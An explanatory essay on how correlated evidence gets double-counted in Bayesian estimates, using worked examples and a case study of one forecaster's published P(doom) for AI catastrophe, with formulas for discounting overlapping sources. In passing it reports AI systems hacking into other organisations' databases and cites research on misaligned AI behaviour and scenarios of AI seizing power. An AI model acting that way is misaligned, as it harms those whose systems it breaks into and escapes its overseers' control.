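# Handling correlated evidence in Bayesian estimates of catastrophic AI risk

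## What makes two pieces of evidence independent?

In Bayesian reasoning, a person starts with a probability for a claim and revises it according to how strongly each new piece of evidence bears on the claim. This works as long as each piece adds new information. When two pieces share a source, a person who gives both full weight counts the shared part twice, an error called double counting.

Estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence are especially prone to counting the same evidence more than once. Many researchers and forecasters state a "P(doom)", their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Some build this estimate in steps, and one forecaster did so by multiplying separate factors. They weigh the arguments, then adjust for what other forecasters believe, for what employees of AI companies say and do, and for the incentives those people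 have. But the other forecasters have read the same arguments, and the employees may have too. Working out how much new information each adjustment adds takes a few tools from probability theory, which are easier to learn from examples about plane crashes and jelly beans.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

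The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, also called the Bayes factor. Schum and Martin, in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, define it for a criminal trial as the probability of the evidence if the defendant is guilty, divided by its probability if the defendant is innocent. A ratio above 1 favours guilt, a ratio below 1 favours innocence, and evidence with a ratio of exactly 1 favours neither, however damning it looks. For example, nervousness in court has a ratio of about 1 if nearly all guilty defendants and nearly all innocent ones are nervous.

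Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If a claim starts at 30% probability and new evidence is twice as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds go from 0.43 to 0.86 and the probability from 30% to 46%. *Evidence Evaluation* (Renooij, 2016) gives an equivalent formula that doesn't use odds. With a starting probability x and a likelihood ratio LR (here 2), the new probability is LR·x / ((LR − 1)·x + 1), which in this example is 0.6 / 1.3. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds, not the probability, so the same evidence moves one person from 1% to about 2% and another from 90% to about 95%.

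### When separate ratios multiply

Now let there be two pieces of evidence, A and B. Their joint ratio follows from the chain rule:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

The last term is the probability of B given A if the claim is true, divided by the probability of B given A if the claim is false. The chain rule needs no assumptions and holds for any two pieces of evidence in either order.

The shortcut is to replace LR(B given A) with LR(B), judging each piece of evidence by itself and multiplying the results. Renooij calls this the naive approach. It is justified if A and B are conditionally independent, meaning that once the truth of the claim is fixed, learning A does not change the probability of B. This must hold both when the claim is true and when it is false. Without conditional independence, the product can still be right by luck because, as Renooij shows, the error from neglecting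 one dependence can offset the error from neglecting another. Nobody can know that this has happened without examining the dependences.

As a shortcut, designers of early expert systems wrote medical and other knowledge as rules, each with its own weight. The program applied that weight regardless of what other evidence it had, even though the weight of one piece of evidence usually depends on the others. Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, examined one such scheme, the certainty factors of the program MYCIN, and argued that the restrictions it places on the rules are rarely valid in practice.

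### Why correlation alone is harmless

It would be natural to think that independent evidence means uncorrelated evidence. For evidence about a single claim that is nearly always wrong.

*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives the example of a plane crash that has a 50% prior probability of being sabotage. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, inspect the site separately, and each is wrong 20% of the time, whether or not the crash was sabotage. Before anyone reports, the chance that Bailey will report sabotage is 50%. If Campbell reports sabotage first, that chance rises to 68%. The two reports are correlated, although the experts have never spoken, because both depend on whether the crash was sabotage. Campbell's report makes sabotage more probable, which in turn makes it more probable that Bailey will report it.

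The two reports are no longer correlated once we condition on whether the plane was sabotaged. Whatever Campbell wrote, Bailey has an 80% chance of reporting sabotage if it happened and a 20% chance if it didn't. Each report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and together they have a ratio of 16, which raises the probability of sabotage from 50% to 94%. Multiplying the ratios double-counts nothing here. It gives the wrong answer only when the pieces of evidence are still correlated after conditioning on the truth.

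The phrase "once the truth is fixed" can mislead, as a puzzle about jelly beans shows. D'Ambrosio (2013) works through a version of it in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*. You hold one of three jars, each equally likely. The first contains one white bean and one black, the second two white, and the third two black. You draw a bean, put it back and draw again, and both draws are white. How probable is it that you hold the all-white jar?

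The draws are independent for someone who knows which jar it is, but not for someone who knows only that it isn't the all-white jar. If the jar is all white, a white bean is certain. If it isn't, the jar is either mixed or all black, and the chance of white is one in four, so a single white draw has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios for two white draws as if they were independent gives 16, which raises the starting odds of 0.5 to 8, or 89%. But the first white bean rules out the all-black jar, so if the jar isn't all white, it must be the mixed one, and the chance that the second bean is white is one in two. The second draw therefore has a ratio of only 2, which makes the combined ratio 8 and the correct odds 4, or 80%.

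The draws are independent if we know which jar they came from, but not if we know only that it wasn't the all-white jar, because two different jars remain possible. Similarly, "AI causes no catastrophe" covers both futures in which progress stalls and futures in which very capable systems turn out to be easy to control. Evidence that rules out one of these changes how much the next piece of evidence should count.

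### Overlap and reinforcement

Double counting is worst when two newspapers reprint the same agency report. D'Ambrosio gives an example from Max Henrion, an early writer on probability in AI. After the Chernobyl accident, you hear on the radio that several thousand people may have died. You doubt it at first, but come to believe it when other stations and the newspapers carry similar reports. Days later, you learn that all the reports relied on a single wire-service story, which was based on one unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow.

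Suppose the first report had a likelihood ratio of 4. If the second newspaper reprints whatever the agency sends, its report was bound to appear given the first, whether or not thousands had died, so its ratio is 1. Someone who started at 30% should be at 63% after one report and still at 63% after ten. Multiplying by 4 for each report would take them to 87% after the second and 96% after the third. D'Ambrosio built a program that assumes two reports are independent until it receives evidence to the contrary. It records that assumption so that it can withdraw it and recompute when the common source comes to light. A person who has simply grown more confident with each bulletin can't do the same, because they have no record of the assumption.

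Most overlap between pieces of evidence is partial. Suppose Bailey reads Campbell's report before writing her own. Pilditch and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a correct report from Campbell halves Bailey's error rate from 20% to 10% and a mistaken one doubles it to 40%. They say it is an open question how a colleague's report *should* change an expert's reliability. If you know that Bailey read Campbell's report but don't know its contents, her verdict of sabotage has a likelihood ratio of 5.25, compared with 4 if she had worked alone. Campbell's verdict still has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the two ratios as if the verdicts were independent gives 21.

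The chain rule gives a much lower figure. Once Campbell has reported sabotage, Bailey will agree with probability 0.9 if there was sabotage and 0.4 if there was none. Her report adds a factor of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25, and the joint ratio is 9. Reading Campbell's verdict made Bailey's agreement more likely in both cases, from 0.84 to 0.90 if there was sabotage and from 0.16 to 0.40 if there was none. Her agreement is now weaker evidence, mainly because she is more likely to repeat Campbell's mistake when there was no sabotage.

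Evidence can overlap even when its sources have had no contact. Schum and Martin consider two witnesses who both testify that the defendant was at the scene. If the first is perfectly credible, the second usually adds nothing, because the jury already knows the defendant was there. As a made-up example, suppose a guilty defendant has a 90% chance of having been at the scene, an innocent one has a 10% chance, and each witness is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. One witness's testimony then has a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Two witnesses' testimony has a ratio of 5.8, rather than the 8.1 you would get by multiplying their separate ratios. Adding more witnesses could never raise the ratio above 9, because they all report the same intermediate fact, and their testimony can't be stronger evidence of guilt than the fact itself.

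These structures are hard to tell apart. In their review *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) imagine a patient who gets the same diagnosis from two doctors. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had similar training. Any of these could produce the same agreement, so the correlation between the diagnoses doesn't show which applies. Each needs its own treatment in a causal diagram, a drawing of what influences what.

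Dependence can also make two pieces of evidence stronger together than the product of their separate likelihood ratios implies. In an example from Schum and Martin, one witness finds the defendant's revolver beside the victim's body in the defendant's apartment, and another heard a revolver shot that seemed to come from the apartment window. The noise is weak evidence by itself, since bangs have many causes. If the jury knows only about the revolver, the defence can argue that somebody killed the victim elsewhere and planted the gun. A shot from the window is hard to reconcile with that argument, so the noise is stronger evidence for a jury that already knows about the revolver. If the noise's ratio rises from 2 to 5 for this reason, and the revolver's is 10, the joint ratio is 50, while multiplying the separate ratios gives only 20.

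Dependent evidence does not always deserve a discount. In a less obvious case involving the same two crash experts, Campbell reports no sabotage, and Bailey reads that report but still reports sabotage. If they had worked independently, their verdicts would cancel and leave the probability of sabotage at 50%. Because Bailey read Campbell's report, the probability is 60%. She has only a 10% chance of being wrong after reading a correct report, so her disagreement suggests that Campbell was wrong. This result depends on the assumed error rates, and it would not hold for an expert who habitually contradicts colleagues.

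### Adding instead of multiplying

This is easier to see on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds of a claim are the logarithm of its odds. Logarithms turn products into sums, so each piece of evidence adds its own amount to the log-odds, and the amount is negative if the evidence is against the claim. In base 2, adding 1 doubles the odds. A probability of 30% has log-odds of −1.22. Evidence with a ratio of 2 adds 1, giving −0.22, which corresponds to the 46% from before.

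Overlap is the amount you subtract from the sum of the separate weights to get the true joint weight. It is negative when the clues reinforce each other.

| Evidence | Separate ratios | Naive product | True joint ratio | Overlap, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts work apart, both report sabotage | 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Two newspapers reprint one agency report | 4 and 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
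| Bailey has read Campbell's report, both report sabotage | 4 and 5.25 | 21 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Bailey has read Campbell's report and contradicts it | 0.25 and 5.25 | 1.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |

Percentages obscure the size of the overlap. In the third row, the naive product raises a starting probability of 50% to 95%, and the true ratio raises it to 90%, so the difference looks small. From a starting probability of 5%, the results are 53% and 32%. The overlap is 1.2 doublings in both cases.

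The log scale also makes it easier to see when a shared starting probability has been counted twice. Suppose two forecasters both begin at 30%, each privately learns something with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the two findings are conditionally independent. Both forecasters are now at 46%. Multiplying their odds gives 0.73, or 42%, which is lower than either forecast even though both findings raise the probability. This happens because the starting log-odds of −1.22 (in base 2) are included twice. Counting them once and adding one doubling for each finding gives 63%. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, remarks that accounts of how to combine independent experts often leave out the term that makes this correction.

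In Kahn's example, two slightly overconfident experts forecast the probability of an event at 70% and 80%, and the starting probability is 50%. If their forecasts are independent given the outcome, the combined probability is 88%, higher than either forecast. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.95 given the outcome, the combined probability is 76%, roughly the average of the two.

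## What happened when one forecaster multiplied separate factors for AI risk?

In June 2025 Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, estimated a 2.76% chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, Robins (2025) gave a number for nearly every step of his reasoning, so readers can check it. He started with 30.63%, an estimate based on the arguments alone, then cut it by a factor of eleven because of what other people believed and did. Later that month he changed the starting figure to 37.5% and the final one to 3.38%. In August 2026 he abandoned most of the method in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026).

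### The baseline

The structure came from Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates and puts his own P(doom) at about 50%. Shapira had listed 11 claims, each of which would be a reason not to expect doom. He called the list the Doom Train, where each claim is a stop and anyone who isn't worried has to get off at one by accepting that claim.

Robins gave each claim a probability of being true, except claim 11 (that the case for doom is bad epistemology). He merged claim 6 (that capabilities will rise at a manageable pace) into claim 5. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that outperforms humans at all significant cognitive tasks, and "soon" as by 2040. "Superalignment" is the task of making a superintelligent system do what its creators want.

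| Claim | June 2025 | Later in 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 15% | 5% |
| 2. AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 3. AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4. Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| 5–6. Humans would stop a misaligned AGI in time | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 7. AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% | 25% | 25% |
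| 8. Superalignment is tractable | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 9. After superalignment, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 10. Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| **Baseline P(doom)** | **30.63%** | **37.5%** | **42.22%** |

Only claim 7 changed during 2025. Robins had split it into three ways an AI might leave the universe alone: it has no goals of its own (2%), its goals match ours by default (40%), or its goals differ from ours but don't call for expansion (8%). In the recorded debate *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins explained to Shapira that he had cut the 40% to 15% after reading a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misaligned behaviour.

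Robins calculated the baseline with a flowchart rather than by multiplying all the rows together. His published percentages reproduce all three totals, to within rounding, if the chart has two routes to doom. On the first, a hostile superintelligence arrives and nobody aligns it, stops it or persuades it to show mercy. This has a probability of 18.5% in the June 2025 version. On the second, the AI is harmless, moral, unambitious or successfully aligned, but claim 9 still fails. The first condition has a probability of 60.8%, and claim 9 fails in one in five of those cases, which adds 12.2%.

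So about two fifths of the original baseline comes from futures in which no AI turns on humanity. Robins described the 80% for claim 9 as the chance of a "utopian future", and said he had nothing but vibes to support it. He counted the other 20% as doom, although he concluded that there was a 2.76% chance that you and everybody you love will be dead.

### The three factors

Robins called the baseline his prior and adjusted it for three things the list had left out.

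He gave a factor of 0.75 to the record of failed predictions of humanity's doom. Religious prophets, Malthusians and people who expected nuclear weapons to kill everyone have all been wrong so far.

Robins gave a factor of 0.2 to the views of superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In a 2023 study, those sceptical of AI risk put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.12% on average. Robins reasoned that if he disagreed with them so widely, he was probably the one who was wrong. He thought this was the strongest argument against doom.

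The last factor, 0.6, was for AI developers and senior government officials, who have the best information and didn't appear worried. Robins considered their incentives here rather than as a separate factor. Companies make money by playing down risks, politicians prefer to talk about problems voters can see, and people tend to be optimistic about technology they are building themselves. But he didn't think they were suicidal, and he expected Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to "pull the plug" if Altman believed that AI would kill his child.

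The final sum was 0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276.

As a Bayes factor, 0.2 means that superforecasters would be five times as likely to give such a low estimate in a world where AI doesn't doom humanity as in one where it does. Robins argued that superforecasters deserve more trust than he does, but he never argued for this difference in likelihood. He came closer to arguing for one with the developers, writing that they would be more likely to believe their work was safe if it was.

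### Probabilities instead of odds

Bayes factors multiply odds, but Robins applied them to probabilities. A baseline probability of 30.63% is equivalent to odds of 0.442. Multiplying those odds by the combined factor of 0.09 gives odds of 0.040, or a probability of 3.8%. In the later version, the odds fall from 0.6 to 0.054, so the correct probability is 5.1% instead of 3.38%.

The same calculation gives an impossible result for survival. If the evidence makes doom 0.09 times as probable, it should make survival 1/0.09, or about 11, times as probable, raising survival from 69.37% to 771%.

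The mistake also caps the answer at 9%. A commenter named Jason pointed out under the 2025 post that the factors were driving the result, since they allowed only outcomes between 0% and 9%. With Robins's arithmetic, even a person certain of doom would come down to 9%. If the same factors are applied to the odds, as Bayes factors should be, someone who starts at 99% ends at 90%. Jason's broader point about the factors driving the result still holds for most people. Starting points from 10% to 50% all end between 1% and 8%, so the three factors would matter more than the whole Doom Train.

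During the debate, Shapira explained that the factors should multiply the odds, not the probability. Robins agreed but kept multiplying probabilities. By the end he had weakened his factors to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, and said his P(doom) had risen from 3% to 8%. Multiplying the odds by the same factors would have given 12%. Shapira considers anything from 10% to 90% sane, and he accepted 8% as within the margin of error. The correct figure of 12% would have been inside his range.

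Multiplying a probability by 0.2 can make sense as an approximation to a weighted average. If you average your own 30.63% with the superforecasters' 0.12%, giving theirs 80% of the weight, you get 6.2%, close to the 6.1% you get by multiplying your own figure by 0.2. Robins later said that his first estimate had given the superforecasters a weight of 80%. But a weight in an average isn't a likelihood ratio, so the chain rule doesn't justify multiplying it with two other factors as if it were one.

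### The overlaps

Even with the right odds, a forecaster can double-count evidence. In the debate, Shapira said Robins was tacitly assuming that his factors were independent and the only ones worth considering. He offered another factor, the mass extinctions in Earth's history, to show how easily someone could raise the estimate again. He didn't claim much for his own list either, and warned viewers not to treat its stops as independent events.

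The same fact can legitimately bear on several steps in the baseline's chain, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps went the way that leads to doom. For example, Robins cites recent cases of AI systems hacking into other organisations' databases as a reason to doubt that intelligence brings moral goodness (claim 4). He also cites the alarm over such incidents as a reason to think people might stop a dangerous AI in time (claim 5). He can use the incidents for both because these are different questions. Using information from the chain again as a separate factor, however, is a problem.

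The superforecasters' estimate may well already account for the historical record. Forecasters often begin by asking how often similar predictions have come true, and in this case none have. If that is partly how the superforecasters got to 0.12%, then the 0.2 factor already includes some of the adjustment made by the 0.75 factor. Robins doesn't give their reasons, so we can't tell from his post how much the two factors overlap.

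The superforecasters' estimate also overlaps with the baseline. Robins stressed that they had spent months in discussion with AI safety advocates, who gave them their best arguments. He meant this as proof that the low number didn't come from ignorance, and it is decent evidence of that. But it also means that the number partly reflects their judgement of arguments he had just weighed himself. Their estimate adds that judgement and whatever else they knew. Some of that other knowledge was presumably in the news, including how AI companies and governments were behaving, and Robins counted that behaviour again in the 0.6.

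In his written reasoning, Robins used the same assumption about what developers want to lower the estimate twice. To justify 20% for claim 5, he wrote that the companies may be reckless but have no "death wish", so they would put their best engineers on any serious threat as soon as they noticed it. To justify the 0.6, he wrote that they aren't "suicidal", so they would stop if they saw a serious threat coming. If the assumption is wrong, both reductions lose this justification.

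He also treated the companies' haste as evidence both for and against risk. Under claim 5, he feared that companies rushing or skipping safety tests would miss the warning signs, but in his reasoning for the 0.6, he took their rushing forward at full speed as a sign that they saw nothing to fear. Haste could be evidence of both, but their lack of fear is not very reassuring if they are too hurried to look for warning signs.

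If most of this overlap is real, the combined factor should be closer to 1 than 0.09 is, and even the corrected 3.8% is too low on Robins's own assumptions. The size of the error depends on how much the factors overlap.

### What the readers said

Jason also suspected that Robins might have picked larger or smaller factors if the baseline had come out differently. Robins had partly anticipated this concern, writing that his P(doom) was 1–5% before he began, that his result fell right in the middle of that range, and that readers should be wary when this happens. He promised that he hadn't set out to confirm what he already thought.

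When Shapira remarked on the same coincidence, Robins answered that the causation ran the other way, and that his gut estimate was 3% because he had been thinking along the lines of these factors all along. That's a fair reply, but it means the match between his gut estimate and his calculation can't be used to check either, because the same considerations went into both. In 2026 Robins recalled that he had used the factors to mark down the baseline because it had "seemed far too high" to him, which is close to what Jason suspected.

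Other commenters disputed the inputs. MildAbandon, who claimed to be a government official, said Robins vastly overestimated what top officials know about new risks and advised him to drop them entirely. Larks answered the claim that AI companies say little about the danger by quoting the head of Google's parent company, who had called the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

The longest exchange was about what the 0.12% measures. Peter Wildeford, who had taken part in the study, said that people routinely misread the figure. He recalled that the question was about literal extinction. He gave that less than 5%, while his P(doom) was 20–30%. Jeroen Willems looked up the definition and found that it was slightly wider. It covered extinction by 2100 and also a collapse that would leave fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for a million years. He added that the study had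 deliberately recruited sceptics, so it revealed little about superforecasters in general. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that an AI could seize all power and still keep more than a million people alive, which many people would call doom but the study wouldn't count.

Unlike those who thought the estimate was too low, Vasco Grilo argued that extinction should be orders of magnitude less likely than losing a tenth of humanity in a year. He based this on the historical distribution of deaths in wars and epidemics, and asked why AI, which would presumably kill people by similar means, should be so different.

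### The 2026 revision

By August 2026 the baseline, which Robins now called his inside view, had risen to 42.22%. He had become more confident that AGI would arrive by 2040 and less hopeful that its intelligence would make it good. These changes were partly offset because several public incidents with AI systems had convinced him that the risks would emerge gradually, with some chance to react.

The change of method mattered much more. He dropped the factors for history and for insiders. For the superforecasters he took a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% and 40% on his own figure:

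0.88 + (42.22 − 0.88) × 0.4 = 17.42%

If he had kept the three old factors and the old way of multiplying, the new inside view would have given 3.8%. Applying the new method to the old inside view of 37.5% would have given 15.5%.

Robins wrote that adjusting by Bayes factors had been "completely wrong", but his reasons concern the factors one at a time. He gave two reasons for dropping the historical record. First, most past prophets of doom were cranks or zealots, while the people warning about AI include leading researchers, and the only comparable case he could think of was nuclear weapons. Second, nobody could ever look back on a human extinction, so the absence of one is not evidence either way. Shapira had made this second point in the debate, where Robins conceded that "Bayes factor" was probably the wrong name but kept the factor at 0.8. The second point doesn't apply to the predictions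 of inevitable global totalitarianism on Robins's original list, because people would have survived to see those come true.

He now thought he had been politically naive about the insiders. Developers might believe in the danger and carry on because they think the benefits are worth it, because they can't stop while their rivals continue, or because they don't mind AI replacing humanity. Officials might have missed the risk or been afraid to mention it. The insiders were also no longer silent. He cited a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help slow the field down. He took this as a reason to ignore the factor, but not to raise his estimate.

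He kept the superforecasters but trusted them less. They have proved themselves on short-term, repeatable questions, but they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. He found no established rule for how far to move towards someone you partly trust, and discussed it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He called the 60% "largely arbitrary" and said he could have adjusted on a logarithmic scale instead. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights would have given 4.9%.

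His reasons do not include double counting or the confusion of probabilities with odds. Dropping two of the three factors removed the overlaps between them, but only as a side effect. The superforecasters' judgement still overlaps with his own reading of the same arguments.

The two probabilities he averaged are also for different events. The 0.88% is the superforecasters' median probability that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. Robins notes that this is a weaker condition than extinction, so if doom means extinction, their figure for it should be even lower. But he also allows that doom can include a permanent dictatorship, which might kill far fewer people, and about a fifth of his 42.22% comes from futures in which the AI is harmless or under control but peace still fails. The superforecasters could think such an outcome much more likely than 0.88%. Their answers vary with the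 event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), which appears to cover the same survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050.

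## How far can overlapping evidence distort an estimate?

Correcting Robins's arithmetic raised his answer to 3.8%, but that figure still assumes that his three factors don't overlap. Nobody has measured how much they overlap. Statisticians have a formula for a simpler case, in which every source is equally good and every pair overlaps to the same degree. In that case, even a small overlap matters a great deal when there are many sources.

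### The discount for equally good sources

Suppose N forecasters judge the same yes-or-no claim. They start from the same probability, and each has shifted it by some amount on the log-odds scale. In the version of the model that Kahn uses, these shifts follow a bell curve, which centres on a positive value if the claim is true and on the negative of that value if it's false, with the same width in both cases. Suppose also that the forecasters are calibrated, so that when one reports that their evidence doubles the odds, it does. Finally, suppose that the shifts of every pair of forecasters have the same correlation r, given whether the claim is true.

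Because the forecasters are interchangeable, only their average shift matters. How much it should count depends on how much it would vary by chance. If one forecaster's shift has variance v, the average of N independent shifts has variance v/N, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Correlated errors cancel less, since each forecaster partly repeats the errors of the other N − 1. The variance of the average is then

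v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

With bell curves of this kind, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is proportional to the shift divided by its variance. Dividing by a smaller variance gives a bigger number, so the average shift of the whole group counts for more than the same shift from one forecaster. It counts for more by a factor of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

The effective number of sources, N / (1 + (N − 1)r), is the number of independent forecasters who would carry as much information as N forecasters with pairwise correlation r. Multiplying each forecaster's log likelihood ratio by 1 / (1 + (N − 1)r) and adding the results applies the same correction person by person. If r is 0, each forecaster gets a weight of 1, which is equivalent to multiplying the likelihood ratios as usual. If r is 1, each gets a weight of 1/N, so the whole group counts as one person.

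As the number of forecasters N grows, the effective number of independent forecasters approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. With r = 0.3, a thousand forecasters and a million forecasters are both equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones.

In *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981), Robert Winkler developed a model of this type for combining estimates of an uncertain quantity and found the combined estimate "quite sensitive" to the degree of dependence. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler called the upper bounds on what you can learn from dependent sources "remarkably low". This result was surprising enough that Morrison and Schmittlein, in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), tried to explain intuitively why one more correlated expert usually adds so little.

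### Ten sources that each double the odds

Suppose ten sources each have a likelihood ratio of 2, and the claim starts at 30%. If the sources are independent, their joint ratio is 2^10, or 1,024. If r = 0.3, the ten sources are equivalent to about 2.7 independent ones (10 / 3.7), and their joint ratio is 2^2.7, or about 6.5.

| Correlation r | Ten sources are worth | Joint ratio | 30% becomes | Ceiling for any number of sources |
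|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,024 | 99.8% | none |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 119 | 98% | 20 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 38 | 94% | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.5 | 74% | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 60% | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 46% | 1 |

The joint ratio falls fastest at the top of the table, where r is small. Raising r from 0 to 0.05 divides it by almost nine, while raising r from 0.5 to 0.55 only lowers it from 3.5 to 3.2. Multiplying the ratios of ten sources therefore gives a result that is far too large, even if the sources overlap only a little. With two or three sources, a small correlation distorts the result much less.

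The same weights explain the results for Kahn's two experts, whose estimates of 70% and 80% are shifts of 1.2 and 2 doublings from their starting point of 50%. If the experts are independent and calibrated, the shifts add up to 3.2 doublings, or 90%. If r = 0.95, each shift gets a weight of 0.51, which leaves 1.65 doublings, or 76%. This result is close to an average because the weights sum to about 1. Kahn gets 88% instead of 90% in the independent case because he shrinks both shifts by a tenth for overconfidence. He says he does the same in the correlated case, but his 76% omits the shrinkage, which would lower it to 74%. With or without the shrinkage, the correlation alone lowers the estimate by about 14 percentage points.

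Kahn also simulated ten experts whose forecasts fitted his assumptions, with correlations of 0, 0.2 and 0.5. Treating the experts as independent worked as well as his full model when the correlation was 0, but got rapidly worse as the correlation and the number of experts increased. Plain averaging did badly when the experts were independent, but matched the full model at 0.5. So averaging is a decent way to combine forecasts when the experts' evidence overlaps heavily, but it wastes information when they don't share much evidence.

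### What the correlation measures

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, explains r with an example in which several analysts estimate a company's revenue from the same document. The document is wrong by some amount, and each analyst adds a misreading of their own. The correlation r is the share of an analyst's error variance that comes from the document. Adding analysts averages out the misreadings but not the document's error, so there is a ceiling on how much they can improve the estimate. Survey statisticians make the same correction, called the design effect, for example when they interview several people from one village, who are more alike than strangers would be.

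Bara simulated the case where half of the variance comes from the document. He calculated 95% intervals as if the reports were independent, then counted how often the intervals contained the truth. They contained it 95% of the time with one report, 83% with four, and 38% with thirty-two. By the formula, those thirty-two reports are worth 1.9 independent ones.

Analysts who use different documents may still all misread them in the same direction, so their estimates aren't necessarily independent. In Bara's model, this raises r and lowers the ceiling further. Bara is writing about AI agents that run on the same underlying model, but the algebra applies equally to people who learned to reason about a subject in the same way.

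Estimating r requires comparing forecasters' errors on questions that have already been resolved, and the question of human extinction has not been. The correlation between forecasters' past answers overstates r, because good forecasters also agree when they are right. Suppose calibrated forecasters have fully independent errors, and each one's evidence typically multiplies the odds by about 2.7 in the right direction. On questions that start at 50%, their log-odds will still have a correlation of one third. Putting one third into the formula would imply that no crowd of these forecasters could be worth more than three of them, when in fact each deserves full weight.

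Even the right r only roughly summarizes the information people share. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025) model a forecaster's information in *Tell Me Why* as a sum of small pieces, some of which other forecasters also hold. Suppose two forecasters hold three pieces each, they share two of the three, and every piece doubles the odds. Each forecaster reports a ratio of 8. Multiplying the two ratios gives 64, but the forecasters hold only four different pieces between them, so the right answer is 16.

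Someone who hears only the two totals, each a ratio of 8, can't tell how much of the evidence behind them is shared. If they know that two thirds of the information usually overlaps, r is 2/3, the two forecasters count as 1.2 independent ones, and the formula gives a joint ratio of about 12. That figure is a compromise, because the right answer this time could be 8, if the shared evidence produced the whole of both totals, or 64, if it produced none of either. Once the first forecaster explains her reasons, the second can see which of his own pieces of evidence are new and add only those. Srinivasan and colleagues show that, in their model, groups that exchange reasons learn faster and end up knowing more than groups that exchange only numbers.

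### Counting each source only once

A source's later reports add information unless they are copies of earlier ones. Counting each source only once, to guard against the large errors that multiplication can cause, throws that information away.

Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured the loss in an artificial world where a short program can compute the exact answer. They built it to test language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any reader. In this world, a hidden fact is either true or false. Two sources each form a reading of it, which may be wrong, and then each issue three reports, any of which may garble that reading. Any single report is right 65% of the time, so taken alone it has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86.

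Shao and colleagues vary the dependence, which is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another from the same source is right. At 0, the sources read the fact perfectly and all errors come from garbling, so the errors are independent. At 1, there is no garbling, and all three reports repeat the source's reading, whether it's right or wrong. Values in between involve both kinds of error. At 0.3, for example, a source reads the fact correctly 75% of the time and garbles 20% of its reports.

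If all three reports from one source agree, they count as 3 independent reports at a dependence of 0, 1.70 at 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at full dependence. The second report adds about half as much as the first at a dependence of 0.3, and a quarter as much at 0.6. The third adds less than a fifth as much as the first at 0.3, and almost nothing at 0.6.

Further matching reports add little because the first three leave little doubt about what the source's reading was, and more reports from the same source can't settle whether that reading is correct. At a dependence of 0.3, the reading itself has a ratio of about 3, and three matching reports already reach 2.87. Even an unlimited number of reports from that source would be worth only 1.77 independent ones. The bell-curve formula comes close for three reports, giving 1.88, but its ceiling at r = 0.3 is 3.3, almost twice the 1.77 above. The 1/r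 ceiling is therefore specific to the bell-curve model. The ceiling can be a good deal lower when the sources share a yes-or-no fact, as with the two witnesses who both placed the defendant at the scene.

Shao and colleagues also calculated the mean squared distance between various simple rules' estimates and the exact probability, across everything the two sources might report. The table gives the square root of that distance, in percentage points, because it is easier to read.

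| Dependence | Three agreeing reports are worth | Error if every report counts in full | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source's majority counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 10 | 15 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

When the dependence is 0.3, keeping only the first report from each source is worse than ignoring the dependence, but at 0.6 it is better. Counting each source's majority verdict as one report is better than either method at both levels.

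The majority rule does better because it handles disagreement correctly. Reports from the same source need a discount only when they agree. When three reports split two to one, the two that contradict each other cancel and the third counts in full, so together they are worth exactly one report at any dependence below 1.

If AI researchers have all read the same arguments and merely repeat them, their opinions should count as one. If each of them has also checked the arguments, however imperfectly, their agreement is worth more than one opinion, although perhaps not much more.

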